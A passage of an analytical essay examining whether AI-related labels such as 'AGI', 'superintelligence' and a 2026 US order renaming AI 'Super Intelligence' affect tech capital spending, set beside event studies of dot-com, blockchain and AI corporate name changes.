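In the same month that it adopted the new label, Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale AI, hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and began offering researchers enormous pay packages. The pay is enough to explain why researchers joined, though some may also have liked the word "superintelligence".

Microsoft set up its own superintelligence team in November 2025. The team's head, Mustafa Suleyman, rejected the idea of a race to AGI and described the goal as "humanist superintelligence", which would stay under human control and concentrate on particular fields such as medicine. Microsoft formed the team at that time because the October 2025 revision of its contract with OpenAI had removed a limit on its freedom to pursue AGI independently.

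Most of the replacements for "AGI" still set a threshold. Amodei described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and thought it could arrive as early as 2026. Superintelligence is a higher threshold than AGI. Nadella's 10 per cent growth is also a threshold, but no single company could win by crossing it. Only Altman's smooth exponential has no threshold. Most of the people who dropped the word still expected the same event, so their change of vocabulary is much better evidence about the effects of the word than about the effects of the belief.

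### Spending before and after

Capital spending is the clearest measure of how fast the largest technology companies are building, and most of it now goes to data centres and chips. The table gives it in billions of dollars for three quarters, from the companies' own results. The middle quarter is the last full one before Altman's CNBC interview and the disappointing launch of GPT-5.

| Company | October–December 2024 | April–June 2025 | October–December 2025 |
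|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 27.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 |
| Microsoft | 22.6 | 24.2 | 37.5 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 14.3 | 22.4 | 27.9 |
| Meta | 14.8 | 17.0 | 22.1 |
| Total | 79.5 | 95.8 | 127.0 |

Spending grew by about 20 per cent in the six months before the retreat and by about 33 per cent in the six months after it. Some of the later spending came from orders the companies placed earlier, so their plans for 2026 are a better guide. In early 2026 Amazon said it would spend about $200 billion that year, up from $132 billion in 2025. Alphabet planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion, about twice its 2025 total, and Meta planned $115 billion to $135 billion, up from $72 billion.

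OpenAI did not slow down either after Altman dismissed the term "AGI". Three months later, in November 2025, he put the company's commitments for computing power at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, so suppliers and investors evidently did not need him to keep using the term.

These figures rule out a large effect from dropping the word, but not a small one. Suppose spending would have grown by 40 per cent if everyone had kept talking about AGI, and the change cut the total by 5 per cent. Growth would then have been 33 per cent (1.40 × 0.95 = 1.33), which is what happened. For the change to have halved spending, growth would otherwise have had to be about 165 per cent in six months, which nobody expected.

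No comparison group can narrow this down, because all four companies heard the same talk while AI was improving quickly and revenue was rising. A critic could add that the word had already had its effect by 2025. If talk of AGI persuaded boards to enter the contest, they might stay in it long after the talk died down, just as the United States kept building missiles after McNamara said there was no missile gap.

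Comparing companies with similar customers but different attitudes to AGI helps a little. Microsoft and Amazon run the two largest cloud businesses. Nadella mocked AGI milestones, while Amazon had a research unit named after AGI. From 2024 to 2025, Microsoft's capital spending rose by 56 per cent and Amazon's by 59 per cent. These similar increases fit the incentive reply. But OpenAI, one of Microsoft's biggest customers, agreed in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of its cloud services, so Microsoft's spending may depend on its customers' finish-line belief even if Nadella does not share it.

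### The order to say "Super Intelligence"

The American government then changed its vocabulary in the opposite direction. Trump proposed the change at the United Nations in September 2026, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). He asked his Truth Social followers to choose between two names, and "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes. On 29 September he signed the executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026).

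The order is an unusually useful test because it changes the name without changing what the name refers to. It tells the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI", and says that it "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in any applicable setting, as quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). But it defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. That definition includes spam filters. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, points out that the scope of federal law stays the same unless Congress amends it, and that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios,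 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

Race framing did not depend on the new name. Trump's January 2025 AI order (Federal Register, 2025) made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and relied on the same legal definition. A November 2025 order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), described the country as "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. Trump rejected a slowdown about two weeks before the renaming and global rules about seven weeks after it.

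The White House may have changed the name to make regulation less appealing. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico's description of an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". If so, the White House at least believed that the label matters. The word is a strange choice for that purpose, though, because researchers who use "superintelligence" often do so to warn that people could lose control of it. Trump himself said in December that the technology might sometimes be "too super", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

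The clearest effect so far is confusion. Giella found a State Department page that introduced a programme as its flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then used "AI" four times further down. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. The confusion could also affect legislation. In the same week, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. He presumably did not mean all AI, but under the government's definition such a ban would cover every AI system in the country. Representative Ted Lieu said that Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier models that are close to superintelligence or have reached it.

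In theory, the new name should weaken belief in a finish line. If the software on an official's laptop is already Super Intelligence, the country has crossed the line and has nothing left to race toward. But officials who hear the phrase every day might instead start to see ordinary AI as enormously powerful and something China must not have. Nobody has yet measured which of these happens.

Two months is too short to show an effect on spending, since companies plan data centres years ahead. Any effect would also be hard to separate from that of the White House Accord, which Trump signed with six technology companies on the same day. California offers a partial comparison, because Governor Gavin Newsom responded by ordering state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". But California and the federal government already disagreed about AI policy, so a later difference between them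 would prove little. A cheaper and better test would be a survey that randomly gave respondents one name or the other, with the statutory definition printed underneath.

### Companies that added dot-com, then removed it

Financial economists have many more name changes to study. They usually measure an abnormal return, which is a share's return minus the return expected given the rest of the market. If a share rises by 12 per cent on a day when similar shares rise by 2 per cent, its abnormal return is about 10 per cent. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of these differences over the days around an announcement.

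The best-known study, *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001) by Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau, examined 95 companies that took internet-related names between June 1998 and July 1999. *Name Changes*, Rau's overview of his own research, puts the cumulative abnormal return at about 74 per cent over the ten days around the announcement. Earlier studies had found that ordinary corporate name changes barely moved share prices.

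A company that renames itself may also be changing its business, which could justify a higher share price. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau therefore compared companies by how much of their business involved the internet, and found a similar gain at every level of involvement. This is the strongest evidence here that a label alone can raise a company's share price. Their conclusion that the gain was permanent is less convincing, because the period they studied ended before the crash of 2000 and the result shows only that the gain lasted during the boom.

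After the crash, Cooper, Rau and other co-authors studied companies that dropped dot-com from their names. Investors rewarded them too, with a cumulative abnormal return of about 64 per cent over 60 days. This is not directly comparable with the 74 per cent, because a longer window leaves more time for other news to move the price. The dot-com label had become an embarrassment, and *When Good Names Go Bad* (2004) traces its loss of legitimacy, starting with the software retailer Egghead, the first company to add "dot-com" to its name.

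Adding a dot-com name thus raised share prices in 1999, and dropping it raised them in 2001. The label's value depended on what investors associated with it at the time. Rau and his colleagues conclude that managers time name changes to take advantage of this. Altman became less keen on the term AGI in the summer when GPT-5 disappointed people, which looks a little like dropping a dot-com name, though OpenAI had no public share price to show how investors reacted. On this interpretation, both sides of the dispute are partly right. Executives adopt and drop labels because it pays, as in the incentive reply, and it pays because some investors respond to labels, as the critics claim.

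A rise in share prices does not necessarily give a company money to spend, so a study of the money investors put into and took out of mutual funds may be more relevant to the investment boom. Cooper, Rau and Huseyin Gulen looked at funds that changed their names to match a fashionable investment style or drop an unfashionable one. In the year before the change, the average fund had an excess outflow of about 5 per cent. In the year after, it took in about 30 per cent more than would otherwise be expected, even though its performance did not improve.

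### Blockchain, Meta and AI

The pattern returned in 2017 with blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind Bitcoin. Bioptix, a maker of diagnostic equipment whose shares had struggled to pass $4 all year, announced in October that it would invest in cryptocurrency businesses and renamed itself Riot Blockchain. According to Stepek's *What's in a name?*, the shares soon reached about $8 and then more than $40. The second jump followed the company's purchase of a stake in a cryptocurrency accounting firm, so the new name doesn't explain the whole rise.

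Jain and Jain (2019), in *Blockchain hysteria*, studied companies that added "blockchain" or "bitcoin" to their names. The companies' shares earned positive abnormal returns for two months, but these had turned negative by five months after the change. Don Autore, Nicholas Clarke and Danling Jiang studied 207 American companies that announced investments in blockchain between 2008 and 2018. According to CXO Advisory's summary, *Stock Returns Around Blockchain Investment Announcements*, they found an abnormal gain of 15 per cent, followed by a 10 per cent reversal over the next month.

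Official filings had a similar effect. Cheng, De Franco and colleagues (2019), in *Riding the blockchain mania*, examined the notices that American companies must file about important events. Investors overreacted to a company's first notice of a possible move into blockchain, though few of the companies had developed a successful blockchain project. The reaction was stronger when Bitcoin was doing well, so the word's effect came largely from the price boom, and it is hard to argue that the word caused the boom.

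When Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021, some investors bought shares in Meta Materials, an unrelated company. Alpha Architect (2021) compares this to the dot-com episode. The Meta case is a cleaner test of a name's effect because Meta Materials had done nothing, so its new buyers could not have been responding to a change in strategy.

Facebook's own shares rose by less than 2 per cent that day and lost more than two thirds of their value over the following year. The company had named itself after the metaverse, a virtual world in which it hoped people would work and play. It still has that name, but its goal has changed, and nearly all its growth in capital spending since 2023 has gone into AI.

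Keenable's *Rename pops of 129–582% in a day, but the gains mostly melt* (2026) counts roughly 27 to 33 American-listed companies that have rebranded around AI since 2023. The one-day jumps in its title come from the most striking cases in both the blockchain and AI waves, and most of the gains later disappeared. The typical effect is probably much smaller, because the paper is a list assembled from the web rather than an event study, and reporters tend to ignore companies whose shares don't move. The companies also adopted the label "AI" rather than "AGI", so the changes are evidence about labels in general, not about a promised threshold.

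### Why small companies move more

Investors rely on a company's name when they know little else. Suppose they have two estimates of what a share is worth. One is $20, based on the company's fashionable name, with a typical error of $10. The other is $10, based on research. A sensible way to combine them is to weight each by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its typical error.

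For an obscure company, the research might have a typical error of $10, the same as the name. The two estimates then get equal weight, and the price is $15. For a heavily studied company, the research might have a typical error of $1, so it gets 100 times as much weight as the name, and the price is about $10.10. The label therefore adds 50 per cent to the price of the obscure company and 1 per cent to the price of the heavily studied one.

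Trading widens the difference because a few thousand excited buyers can double the share price of a company worth $20 million, but not of one worth $3 trillion. Professional investors who think a tiny company is overpriced may also find it difficult or expensive to bet against it. Autore and colleagues found that the effect of blockchain announcements was concentrated in "lottery-type" shares, which offer a small chance of a very large gain.

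The dot-com results therefore do not show that Microsoft's value depends on what Nadella calls his goal, but they do not rule out an effect on large companies either. A 1 per cent change in the value of a $3 trillion company is $30 billion, but it would be hard to see because the shares of large technology companies often move that much on a day with no news.

Studying a company closely also helps only with questions that research can answer. Analysts know Microsoft's revenue to the nearest million, but they can't estimate precisely what an AI that could do most human work would earn for its owner, so a label can have more influence on that part of the share price. In 2019 OpenAI had no revenue and an unfamiliar technology, so it resembled the dot-com companies more than today's Microsoft. If the word AGI ever brought in money that a plainer description would not have, it probably did so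 then, although OpenAI's main investor that year was Microsoft, which could afford to study the technology for itself.
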